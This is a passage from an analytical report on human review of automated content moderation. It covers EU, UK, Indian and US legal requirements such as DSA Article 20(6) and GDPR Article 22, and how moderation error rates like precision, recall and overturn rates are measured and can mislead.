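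Marsden and Meyer endorsed the council. They called the Principles a step towards self-regulation without audits, which they ranked last among six options, partly because companies that refused to cooperate would face no sanction. But they also thought legislation might be premature and hazardous for free expression, so they placed the council under formal self-regulation. Under that option, the regulator can expel members that do not perform, although expulsion might have little effect on a very large platform.

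### Opaque people and late reasons

The complaint that nobody can see how software reaches a decision also applies to people. Research that Crootof and colleagues cite suggests that people may not know why they chose as they did. Software even has an advantage, because a deployed model should give the same output when an auditor reruns it on the same input, while a tired moderator who sees the nurse's photograph twice may decide differently the second time.

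The reply is that institutions have long experience of dealing with opaque people, by questioning decision-makers and looking for errors in their reasoning. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom Crootof and colleagues quote, argues that conventional decision systems demand reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to error. This reply is good wherever somebody does the questioning, but much weaker for a moderator who spends fourteen seconds on each item and whose name the user never learns.

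Reviewers may also decide first and write their reasons afterwards. How much this matters depends on what the reasons are for. An appeal body deciding whether to restore the nurse's photograph needs to know whether the rule and the image support the removal, and reasons written afterwards can be sound on that point. But engineers who want to repair the classifier need to know what triggered it, and a moderator who saw just the software's verdict can only guess. Crootof and colleagues call such an explanation little more than a rationalisation.

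Reasons can also give people unwarranted confidence in a decision. Crootof and colleagues describe a study in which Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI took part in them. A human signature might therefore raise confidence in a removal without making it more accurate.

### Who takes the blame

In 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system let helmsmen transfer steering control to another station without realising it, and the indicator showing which station had control was too small to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. According to a news investigation that Crootof and colleagues cite, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

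The researcher M.C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs blame and protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact and protects the driver. In moderation, a platform that has a contractor confirm each removal could describe every scandal as a reviewer's mistake, although its managers chose the threshold and the quota. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight often legitimises faulty systems without addressing their faults. A legislature that would have refused an unreliable classifier may accept it if a person reviews its decisions.

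Neither criticism shows that human review has to shift blame. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly be responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision, though few moderators working to a quota have all four. A law can also hold the company liable no matter who made the decision. This addresses legal blame but does less to address Green's concern, because a fully liable company can still point to its reviewers as proof that its system is safe.

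### One post or the whole system

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek objects that reviewing posts one by one addresses the wrong problem. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she argues that the pertinent questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she uses this argument to criticize laws that give users ever more individual rights. She argues that the key decisions come before any single case, and writes in the abstract that more individual process produces "accountability theater rather than actual accountability".

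The hypothetical 10,000 posts illustrate this, since lowering the removal threshold raised wrongful removals from 4 to 24. If six of those 24 users appeal and win, the other 18 posts stay down, and the question of whether the threshold should have moved doesn't come up in any of the six appeals. Violations that the software missed lead to no appeal unless somebody reports them. The online journal Jotwell's review of Douek's article makes the same point, that case-by-case review misses systemic failures and provides inadequate remedies.

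Douek also thinks appeals would overwhelm any realistic workforce. Griffin and Stallman agree in their Verfassungsblog article, noting that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. Whether they are right depends on how many users appeal and how carefully reviewers check each appeal. If users contested 1% of those removals and each review took thirty seconds, about 190 people working eight hours a day could handle them. If users contested 10% and each review took five minutes, the work would take nearly 19,000 people. The objection is therefore much stronger against careful review, which is the kind worth having, than against a quick glance.

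Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees that moderation is a system but rejects the choice between focusing on the system and focusing on individual cases, because individual decisions are parts of the system and understanding it requires knowing about them. She also argues that Douek based the "standard picture" of moderation she attacks on a narrow reading of eight works, and that treating individual process as a mistake could undo protections that advocates fought hard to win. Klonick wrote one of the eight works, so she has a stake in the dispute, but her point about individual decisions holds even if Douek is right about the literature.

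A single case can also lead to an examination of the whole moderation system. Meta's Oversight Board used one case to recommend an independent inquiry into whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, including in its use of automation. Meta responded by commissioning a human rights due diligence exercise, according to the Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale Starting with Israel and Palestine*. The Board's request was narrower than the full, independent public audit that two civil-society groups, Mnemonic and Access Now, had wanted it to call for. Making the request also required a body that could look beyond the post under review, which a moderator working through a queue has little opportunity to do.

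Griffin and Stallman would have policy experts review representative samples of decisions and use what they learn to improve the software. A sample can expose errors that no user complained about, including a bias that is invisible in any single case. But unless the nurse's photograph happened to be in the sample, a person might never review her complaint.

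## What the law requires

Whether a user has a right to human review of a moderation decision depends on where they live and what the platform did to their post. In the European Union, users can insist that software alone does not decide their complaints, though lawyers disagree about how much a person must do. They generally have no right to human review before a post is removed. In the United States, a state that required platforms even to explain their decisions to users would have to defend its law under the First Amendment.

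### The Digital Services Act in the order a user meets it

The DSA's duties begin before a user posts anything. Under Article 14, a platform's terms must describe how it moderates content, "including algorithmic decision-making and human review", and how its complaint system works. The platform must also enforce those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. Enarsson (2025) points out in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* that Article 14 is about communication with users and does not itself require human review. Under that article, a platform could let software make every initial decision if it disclosed this in its terms.

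If another user reports the photograph as illegal, Article 16 applies. It requires hosting services to accept such notices electronically and to decide on them in a timely, diligent, objective and non-arbitrary way. Software may make the decision, as long as the platform tells the person who sent the notice that it was automated. A host that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability, so a notice also puts pressure on the platform. Legislators reduced that pressure, as Husovec (2024) describes in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*. The Commission's draft treated any complete notice as giving the platform knowledge. Under the final text, a notice gives the platform knowledge only if a diligent provider could see, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is clearly illegal.

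If the platform removes the photograph, Article 17 entitles the nurse to a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, the legal or contractual ground for the decision, the ways to challenge it and, where relevant, the use of automation. The duty also covers restrictions on visibility, payments, accounts and access to the service. It does not apply to deceptive commercial spam, some official orders or users whose contact details the platform lacks. Husovec notes that platforms are allowed to use software to write the statement, and he expects large platforms to do so. Software may therefore both remove the nurse's photograph and write an accurate explanation of the removal, with no person involved in either.

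Under Article 20 of the DSA, a user whose content a platform restricts has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. A user whose notice the platform rejected has the same right. The platform must give a reasoned decision and promptly undo its mistakes. Husovec infers that it must keep restricted content for those six months, since it could not otherwise restore it. Article 20(6) requires staff to take part in deciding complaints, which is the only stage of an ordinary moderation dispute at which the DSA requires human involvement in the platform's decisions. Small and micro businesses do not have to offer this complaint process.

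Under Article 21, the nurse can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to accept its decision. The body must be impartial and expert, but Article 21 has no equivalent of Article 20(6)'s rule against automated decisions.

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish periodic reports on automated moderation, with indicators of accuracy and possible error rates, although the DSA does not define accuracy. Platforms must also describe the training and support they give moderators, but Enarsson observes that the article does not oblige them to give any. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report their moderation staff and accuracy indicators for each official EU language. A Maltese user could therefore find out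 how many moderators read Maltese.

### The two readings of Article 20(6)

Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely" by automated means. Some lawyers take this to mean that a person must look at every complaint. Others think it is enough for people to supervise the complaint system.

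A platform might receive 1,000 complaints, use software to reject 900 of them, and have staff check 50 of those rejections and decide the remaining 100 complaints themselves. The platform may well have complied if the law requires only that staff supervise the system, but if a person must look at every complaint, it broke the law with each of the 850 rejections that no one checked.

Griffin and Stallman defend the supervisory reading in their Verfassungsblog article. They concede that individual review could at first seem the most natural interpretation, but argue that the word "supervision" leaves room for a higher-level role. Their main evidence is Recital 58, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, which calls for complaint-handling systems that are accessible, lead to fair outcomes and are "subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, the quoted phrase describes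 the systems, so Griffin and Stallman conclude that people must review the complaint system as a whole, but not necessarily each decision it produces.

They are right about the grammar of the recital, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has long held that a recital cannot justify departing from a law's operative text. The operative text here, Article 20(6), is about decisions. It refers back to paragraph 5, which concerns the "reasoned decision in respect of the information to which the complaint relates", meaning the answer to one complaint. If software rejects the nurse's complaint and nobody opens it, that decision seems to rest on automated means alone. The supervisory reading also makes the words "and not solely" almost redundant, because a system that staff properly supervise would already satisfy the first half of the sentence.

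Enarsson takes the stricter view that the DSA requires human review when a user contests a decision, though she does not argue the point at length. She likens the rule to the data protection law on "solely" automated decisions, where "solely" applies to each decision separately. Husovec's position is less clear. He says that humans must oversee complaint decisions, which fits either reading, but he also expects at least a proper response to the complainant's objections. A platform might struggle to provide that if humans review only a sample of complaints.

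There are good objections to the stricter reading too. "Supervision" is an odd word for what a person does when deciding a case. The rule also makes no exception for complaints that succeed, so under this reading a platform would break it if its software restored the nurse's photograph within a second, even though nobody would gain from making her wait for a moderator. And the right to complain extends to people whose notices the platform rejected, so the number of cases could be very large.

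Some of this difficulty disappears if one human judgment can cover several complaints. When 400 users complain about the removal of identical copies of a photograph, a qualified person could judge the photograph once and let software apply that judgment to every complaint. The decisions would then rest partly on human judgment. This would not work if some users had posted the photograph to teach and others to harass someone.

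On balance, the stricter reading fits the operative text better, at least for complaints that the platform rejects. Even under that reading, a person could look at each complaint for only five seconds. The phrase "appropriately qualified" is the best argument against such brief review, but the DSA does not define it, and Husovec expects that future codes of conduct may have to. Enarsson noted in 2025 that the Court of Justice had not given clear guidance. The Commission's October 2025 preliminary findings against Meta's appeals process don't settle the question either, because they concerned the explanations and evidence that users could submit.

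### How other EU laws word the requirement

EU legislators have described the human role differently in different laws.

| Provision | Words about people | What people must examine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | "not solely" automated, under qualified staff | Disputed: each complaint or the system | After a complaint |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | decisions "subject to human review" | The individual removal or block | After a complaint |
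| Terrorist Content Regulation, Article 5(3) | "human oversight and verification" | The tools and, probably, some of their results | While the tools are in use |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22(3) | a right to "human intervention" | The individual decision | When the affected person asks |

The Copyright Directive of 2019 makes platforms liable for users' uploads unless they obtain licences or make serious efforts to keep infringing copies off the service. In practice this encourages upload filters, which may block lawful uses such as parody. Article 17(9) therefore requires human review of decisions to remove or disable uploads, though a filter can still block a lawful upload before that review. In a 2022 case that Poland brought, the Court of Justice treated this review as part of a complaint mechanism that protects free expression when a filter wrongly blocks lawful content.

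The wording of the copyright rule supports both sides of the argument over the DSA. Legislators had already plainly required human review of individual decisions in that rule, so their choice of different words in Article 20(6) suggests they meant something different. But they used the phrase "human review" again in Recital 58, perhaps with the copyright rule in mind.

Under Article 5 of the Terrorist Content Regulation, platforms that use technical measures to find terrorist material must have safeguards against removing lawful content, in particular "human oversight and verification". "Verification" suggests that somebody checks actual results as well as the software's general performance, but the regulation does not set a number or share of results to check. Such a check should prevent the removal of, for example, a journalist's report that contains part of an execution video. The regulation's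 one-hour deadline applies to removal orders from public authorities. The authority has already judged the content, and the platform has very little time to judge it again.

Under the European Media Freedom Act, before a very large platform suspends a recognised media service or restricts its content for breaking the platform's terms, it must give its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. The Act does not require a person to read the reply. The Digital Services Act does not give users this chance to reply before a restriction takes effect.

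### "Solely automated" in data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions of any kind that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Posts and accounts usually count as personal data because a platform can connect them with an identifiable user, so Article 22 can apply to moderation.

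In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on that score in making its own decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied scores to banks, which refused loans to applicants with poor scores in almost every case. A bank employee's signature on the refusal would not necessarily take the case outside Article 22.

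The same reasoning could apply to a platform that buys hate-speech scores from a supplier, or whose moderators confirm nearly everything its own classifier flags. Guidance from European data protection authorities similarly says that token human involvement is not enough, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A platform that wanted to rely on its moderators' involvement would need records showing that they had assessed the posts themselves.

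The user's rights also depend on which exception the platform relies on. If the platform says that automated moderation is necessary to perform its contract with the user, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the user a right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. If it argues instead that the DSA authorises automated moderation, the DSA has to supply the safeguards, and the user's protection depends on how the dispute over Article 20(6) is resolved.

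The Court of Appeal in Ghent took the contract route in June 2024. *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) reports that Meta had deleted several of a politician's posts, put warnings on his Facebook page, and reduced the page's reach, which is known as shadowbanning. Meta could show human intervention for only one of these sanctions. The court found that the deletions and warnings did not affect him significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but that the shadowban did, because a politician depends on reaching people. It ruled the shadowban unlawful partly because no person had been involved and he had no way to contest it, and it awarded damages.

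Under this approach, a politician whose page Meta hides can demand human intervention even if the supervisory reading of the DSA is correct, because the DSA leaves the GDPR in force. The nurse probably cannot demand it over one deleted photograph. She would have a much better case if she made her living from online classes and lost her whole account.

Stolle reports that the court also found the deletions unlawful because Meta had not properly informed users about automated decision-making under Article 13 of the GDPR. This part of the judgment is harder to follow, because that duty refers to decisions covered by Article 22, and the court had just held that the deletions were not significant enough to be covered. Other courts may not extend the duty so far.

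### The man who disappeared from search

Users may struggle to learn that a platform has restricted their account, as a Dutch case shows. On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić posted on X about criticism of European plans to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. His post linked to a news article and contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post, and X hid his account and posts from search. X never notified him, according to the district court's GDPR ruling of 4 July (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). He found out from other users who could not find him.

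After further review, X lifted the restriction on 16 October because it had been a mistake. It did not tell Mekić that either. By then he had asked X for his personal data and for an explanation of any automated decisions. X's only reply within the one-month legal deadline referred him to parts of its privacy policy, which the court found far too general. Mekić had to go to court for an explanation even though the review had corrected the error.

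The court ordered X to explain the automated decision, including the factors involved, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. X also had to provide information about any reputation scores and about "Guano", its internal log of actions on accounts, or pay €4,000 for each day of delay. A day after this GDPR ruling, the same court decided Mekić's separate claim under the DSA. It found that X had breached its duties to state reasons and to provide a contact point (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). As far as Leerssen knew, the ruling was the first to award damages under the DSA (2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*).

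X appealed against the GDPR order and largely lost. The ruling came on 14 April 2026, according to *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, a set of questions from the Dutch members of parliament Kathmann and Dassen (2026). X had released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, citing trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and rejected most of its trade-secret claims because X had identified no concrete harm (ICTRecht, *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog*, 2026).

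The court did allow X to withhold exact timestamps. It accepted that people running bots could exploit knowledge of how quickly X's systems respond, and considered the date of each action sufficient for Mekić. The security concern is reasonable, but the date alone doesn't show whether a moderator had time to read the post.

### The AI Act and the proposed change to Article 22

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has much more detailed rules on human oversight, including a requirement that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias. But it applies only to "high-risk" systems, and content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Parliament tried to add the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend content, but the final agreement left them out. The Commission can extend the list,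 but for now AI moderation on the largest platforms falls mainly under the DSA's rules on assessing and reducing risks.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with rules on when companies may make them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make the contract exception easier for platforms to use. Users would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. The existing Article 22 applies unless Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

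### Britain, India and the United States

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses rubber-stamping by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful. This test is clearer than the EU's unqualified "solely", since a moderator who clicks "approve" without looking has not been meaningfully involved. But British companies can make most significant decisions automatically as long as they inform people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The stricter definition therefore extends these safeguards to more decisions without requiring a person to make them.

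India's IT Rules of 2021 clearly require supervision of a system. Large social media companies must try to use automated tools to identify material depicting rape or child sexual abuse, and exact copies of content they have already removed under the rules. They must arrange "appropriate human oversight" of the tools, including a periodic review of their accuracy, fairness, bias and effects on privacy. When a company removes content on its own initiative, the user must also get a chance to dispute the removal, and a grievance officer in India must oversee the mechanism for resolving disputes. The DSA requires oversight of the decisions rather than the mechanism, which is another reason to doubt the supervisory reading of Article 20(6).

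In the United States, Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that required large platforms to explain removals. Texas also required platforms to let users appeal and to answer within 14 days, excluding weekends, but did not require a person to decide appeals. Florida required a "thorough rationale" for each removal and allowed damages of up to $100,000 per claim. One federal appeals court found Florida's explanation requirement probably unconstitutional because it would burden the platforms' editorial decisions, while another upheld the Texas requirements.

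The Supreme Court set aside both rulings in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) because neither court had properly considered the full range of services and activities the laws covered. The majority said the First Amendment protects choosing which posts to include in a feed such as Facebook's as a form of expression. It told the lower courts to ask whether the required explanations would unduly burden that expression. A state could therefore still require some explanations, but a rule requiring careful human review of every complaint would be much more burdensome than one requiring a form notice, and harder to defend.

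### What covers an automated fact-check

Suppose software decides that a post about how many libraries closed is false, and the platform moves it down in users' feeds. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act lists demotion among the visibility restrictions. If the platform demotes the post for breaking its terms, the user should receive a statement of reasons and can complain under Article 20. The platform must reverse the demotion if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. A person or software may therefore have to recheck how many libraries closed, and a moderator who knows the platform's rules well may not be qualified to do that.

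The law is less clear on whether a platform must explain a temporary demotion based on a prediction. Husovec distinguishes between restrictions that target specific posts, which need individual explanations, and general changes to a recommender system, such as reducing the reach of violent content, which need only public disclosure. Meta demotes suspected misinformation while it waits for a fact-checker. This has features of both, because a general model makes the predictions but Meta applies them to particular posts. The case for requiring an individual explanation seems stronger, because the user loses readers over a suspicion about one post.

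The dispute is sharper when a platform only adds a label. Husovec argues that labelling is not a visibility restriction unless the platform also restricts the original content, for example by blurring a picture. He therefore concludes that a label alone triggers neither the duty to state reasons nor the right to complain. Some entries in the DSA Transparency Database treat labels as visibility restrictions, but he found that they all came from Facebook. Husovec's interpretation is closer to the text because a labelled post remains just as easy to find and read, although one could argue that a "false" label restricts the post by putting readers off. Under his interpretation, users of Meta's services could complain under the DSA about a "False" rating, which brings a demotion, but usually not about "Missing Context", which generally adds only a label.

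Other laws may still protect the user. Stolle reports that the Ghent court found Meta's warning on the politician's page unlawful, partly because the contract did not provide for such a label. In 2020, a higher regional court in Karlsruhe ruled against the German fact-checker Correctiv over a "partly false" verdict on a magazine article on Facebook. The article reported on an open letter about climate change, and the court thought readers would take the verdict as a judgment on the magazine's own reporting. American courts have been less receptive to such claims. In 2022, a federal court in California dismissed the journalist John Stossel's defamation claim over fact-check labels on his videos, treating the labels as protected opinion.

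None of these laws requires a person to approve a fact-checking verdict before publication. The AI Act comes closest, because Article 50 requires organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A publisher of automated fact-checks can therefore either have an editor review them and take editorial responsibility, or tell readers that AI wrote them.

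The voluntary codes do not clearly add a requirement for human review. The EU's code on disinformation, which became a code of conduct under the DSA in July 2025, commits participating platforms to work with fact-checkers, but does not oblige them to have a person approve every label their software applies. The International Fact-Checking Network's code has five commitments, which cover impartiality, sources, funding, methods and corrections. None requires a person to approve each verdict, although an organisation that published unchecked output might find it difficult to meet the standards on sources and methods. A platform that is not a fact-checking organisation need not sign the network's code. In the EU, such a platform could let software judge the claim about the libraries and attach a "false" label with no explanation. If Husovec is right, the user would then have no right under the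 DSA to have a person review the label, even after complaining.

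## What an error rate measures

Because the DSA does not define the accuracy that platforms must report, a platform can truthfully call a filter 99% accurate even if most of the posts it removes break no rules.

Suppose users publish 10 million posts, and 0.5% of them, or 50,000, break a rule. A filter catches 90% of the violations and wrongly removes 1% of the other posts. Every decision has one of four outcomes.

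| | Post breaks the rule | Post does not break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filter removes it | 45,000 true positives | 99,500 false positives (wrongful removals) |
| Filter leaves it up | 5,000 false negatives (misses) | 9,850,500 true negatives |

The four common rates combine these numbers in different ways.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (45,000 + 9,850,500) / 10,000,000 | 99.0% |
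| Precision | Share of removed posts that broke the rule | 45,000 / 144,500 | 31.1% |
| Recall | Share of rule-breaking posts that the filter removed | 45,000 / 50,000 | 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of innocent posts that the filter removed | 99,500 / 9,950,000 | 1% |

The filter correctly leaves up 99 of every 100 innocent posts, but more than two thirds of its removals are mistakes because innocent posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of posts that break the rule. If 5% of posts broke the rule, the same filter would have a precision of 83%. To reach 95% precision at the original base rate while still catching 90% of violations, it could wrongly remove only about one innocent post in 4,200.

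Accuracy stays high because the millions of acceptable posts that the filter leaves alone count as correct decisions. A filter that removed nothing would be 99.5% accurate, more accurate than the one in the example.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show the same effect with real comments in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter was almost 95% accurate, but it found only 33% of the toxic comments, and 58% of the comments it removed were toxic. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook reported accuracy that rounds to 100% and recall of 52% for the second half of 2025.

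Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" in the DSA should mean precision and recall. Low precision means that the platform is restricting speech it should allow, while low recall means that it is leaving up material such as hate speech. They advise against relying on the F1 score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter in the example scores 0.46. A filter with 90% precision and 31% recall would score the same, although it would rarely remove a permitted post and miss most violations. The EU's common templates for transparency reports now have separate fields for accuracy, precision and recall.

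Some mistakes do not appear in any of these rates. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, part of a curriculum from the Trust and Safety Professional Association, lists "wrong selection" as a separate kind of error, in which the platform is right to act but applies the wrong penalty or policy. If a moderator bans an account for a post that deserved a warning, the four-way table counts the decision as a true positive. The rates also give every error the same weight, whether the platform bans a user who left years ago or a company that depends on its account.

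### Error against the rule, the law or the truth

A platform can change its error rate by changing its rules, even if its decisions stay the same. In the earlier example, removing the nurse's photograph was a wrongful removal because the nudity rule exempted medical images. If the platform dropped that exemption, the same decision would count as a true positive and precision would rise, although the photograph would still be legal. Truth is a third standard, since a post that misstates how many libraries closed may not break any law or platform rule.

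Most published moderation figures measure decisions against the platform's own rules. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "later confirmed as accurate". The removals were for breaking TikTok's terms and policies. The 97.6% is a precision figure, despite the word "accurate", and TikTok gave its overall accuracy as 91.8%.

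The other large platforms' figures probably also measure mistakes mainly against their own rules, because Trujillo and colleagues found that most platforms cite those rules for nearly all the actions they take on their own initiative. When content breaks both the law and their rules, LinkedIn and Pinterest record only the rule violation. A regulator therefore cannot use these figures to tell how much legal speech a platform removes.

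Measuring error against the law is possible but harder. Wei and colleagues say somebody would first have to turn the legal definitions into instructions that a skilled person without legal training could apply. Some borderline posts might have to wait for a court ruling.

Research figures often use another standard. In the keyword test, at least ten people had judged each comment, and it counted as toxic if half of them said it was. The 33% recall therefore measures agreement with their vote. Accuracy figures for automated fact-checking usually measure agreement with professional fact-checkers' verdicts, which are the closest practical substitute for the truth.

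### When reviewers disagree

All of these rates require someone to judge which decisions were right, and trained people often disagree. Two of Meta's reviewers reached opposite conclusions about the Pakistani politician's speech. If a platform had removed that video and later included it in a quality check, the reviewer doing the check would determine whether the removal counted as correct or wrongful.

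Wei and colleagues give a useful example of how a high rate of agreement can mislead. Two people labelled 100 Reddit comments as personal attacks or not, and they agreed on 96. But most comments were plainly harmless, so two people labelling at random in the same proportions would also have agreed most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

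Kappa was 0.69, which puts chance agreement at about 87%. Together, the figures imply that the two people agreed on only five of the nine comments that at least one of them considered an attack. If each had flagged seven, the second person would have had a precision of 71% judged against the first, and a filter with the same precision might be doing as well as a trained human. The sample was small, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a precision figure is hard to interpret without a human figure to compare it with.

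Reviewers are likely to disagree more when they check removals than when they check all posts, because many wrongful removals are borderline cases. If precision rises from 96% to 97%, the software may have improved, or a stricter group of reviewers may have checked the removals.

In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook asked it to publish precision and recall. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, according to Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Facebook was right, but it already used these measures internally and could have published them with the rate at which two reviewers agreed on the same posts.

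Measuring agreement requires more than one person to judge the same case, so a platform that sends every case to a single reviewer has no record of disagreements between reviewers. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that predicts which cases moderators will disagree about and recommends them for review by a panel. Moderators expected it to reveal disagreements they had been missing.

### Where the rate comes from

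A published error rate may come from re-reviewing a random sample, from the outcomes of complaints, or from the company's assertion.

Re-review is the best source of error rates. To estimate precision, people judge a random sample of removals again and count how many they confirm. If precision is around 95%, about 1,800 removals are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point.

Recall is much harder to estimate because people have to find violations among the posts that the filter left up. In the example of 10 million posts, only about one in 2,000 of those is a miss, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about five. The sample needed is roughly

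n = (1.96 / e)² × (1 − p) / p

where p is the share of misses among the posts left up and e is the acceptable relative error, at 95% confidence. To estimate the misses to within 20%, people would have to judge about 189,000 posts. At the 600 comments an hour that the annotation for Wei and colleagues' Reddit study averaged, this would take 315 hours. A large platform could afford that for one rule, but the cost multiplies with every rule and language.

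Wei and colleagues use stratified sampling to reduce the labeling work. A classifier scores the posts that stayed up, and the researchers sort them by score into, say, eight equal groups. People label 50 posts from each group, then label more from the groups where the answers vary most. The final estimate weights each group by its size. A poor classifier increases the number of labels needed but does not bias the estimate, because people still judge every sampled post. In the test on news comments, the method needed about 940 labels instead of 2,247. On six Reddit communities, it reduced the number of labels by between 15% and 42%.

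As outsiders, Wei and colleagues could not see all the comments that Reddit's moderators had removed, so they assumed that every removal was correct. Their recall figures for Reddit are therefore maximums. A platform does not need to make this assumption, because it can examine its own removals.

Re-review can miss errors even when the sample is large and random. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta point out in their theoretical paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that a platform's checkers share its rulebook, training and tools. If everyone misreads a rule in the same way, the checkers will confirm the mistake.

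TSPA also describes a cheaper test, in which a platform picks cases it has already judged and sends them back through its normal process. This is useful for testing how the process handles particular difficulties, but the error rate on hand-picked cases may differ greatly from the rate on ordinary posts.

Complaint outcomes are easy to use because the records already exist. A platform can define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody has overturned. Agarwal and colleagues note that the DSA permits this definition and say it is tautological to check such a figure against complaints.

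Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly, and reverses 20,000 of the removals after users complain. If accuracy is defined as the share of removals that are not reversed, the platform is 98% accurate. The next year it makes the same number of removals and mistakes but grants only 5,000 complaints, and its accuracy rises to 99.5%. If it hid the complaint form and received no complaints, it would be 100% accurate. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, would be 90% in all three cases.

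Complaints cannot show that an accuracy figure is wrong if the figure only restates how many complaints succeeded. If 400,000 succeeded, the platform would report 60% accuracy, and that would still be correct by its own definition.

The overturn rate is the share of *contested* decisions that the platform reverses. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested. That does not mean that 30% of all their decisions were wrong, because users who complain may have unusually strong cases or may be more persistent.

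Complaints can still draw attention to a problem. Davy reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, while the number of appeals stayed level and the number of successful appeals more than doubled. He concludes that wrongful removals increased at least somewhat. This is a reasonable inference, though Meta could also have started granting appeals more readily.

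A company's assertion is the weakest source. TikTok (2025) listed "Strong accuracy against violative content" as a key insight in its report for the first half of that year. Even a precise figure such as 97.6% "later confirmed" is only an assertion until readers know who confirmed the decisions and how the company chose them. The EU's templates require platforms to describe how they calculated their figures, so readers should at least be able to tell whether a rate came from a sample or from complaints.

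### The minimum that reversals establish

Complaints can show that a platform makes more mistakes than it said it would accept, even though they cannot establish how many it makes. Agarwal and colleagues start from the fact that each genuine reversal is a wrongful removal that the platform has admitted, so there must be at least as many wrongful removals as genuine reversals. This minimum holds even if only confident users or professional creators appeal, because the count would then miss many wrongful removals but would still include only wrongful ones.

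The check requires an error budget, the highest error rate that the platform declared in advance it would accept. If D is the number of removals, R the number of reversals, ε the share of reversals that were not genuine admissions of error, and b the budget, the platform exceeded its budget when

(1 − ε) × R / D > b

In the paper's example, a platform removes one million posts and later reverses 47,000 of the removals. Its budget for wrongful removals is 3%, or 30,000 posts, but the reversals amount to an admission that 4.7% were wrongful. Some of the reversals may themselves be mistakes, but the platform stayed within its budget only if at least 17,000 of them (36.2%) were. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even figure so that readers can judge whether it is plausible.

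No one has to wait for all the complaints to arrive to see that the platform has exceeded its budget. That happens at reversal 30,001, when about 64% of the eventual total has come in.

The conclusion could still be wrong if the platform miscounts the reversals. All 47,000 must concern removals from the same million. A platform that counts the reversals it made in March may include posts it removed in February. The platform must also count each removal only once and leave out posts it restored for other reasons, such as those restored in bulk after engineers withdrew a faulty classifier. Agarwal and colleagues consider mismatched records the most likely explanation when the check appears to show a breach.

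The person deciding the appeal must also apply the same rule to the same evidence, just as strictly. If the nurse supplies a course handout proving that her photograph is medical, Agarwal and colleagues would treat the restoration as a new decision. The original removal may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, though she would still call it a mistake. The method also doesn't apply to a platform that restores posts whenever it is in doubt.

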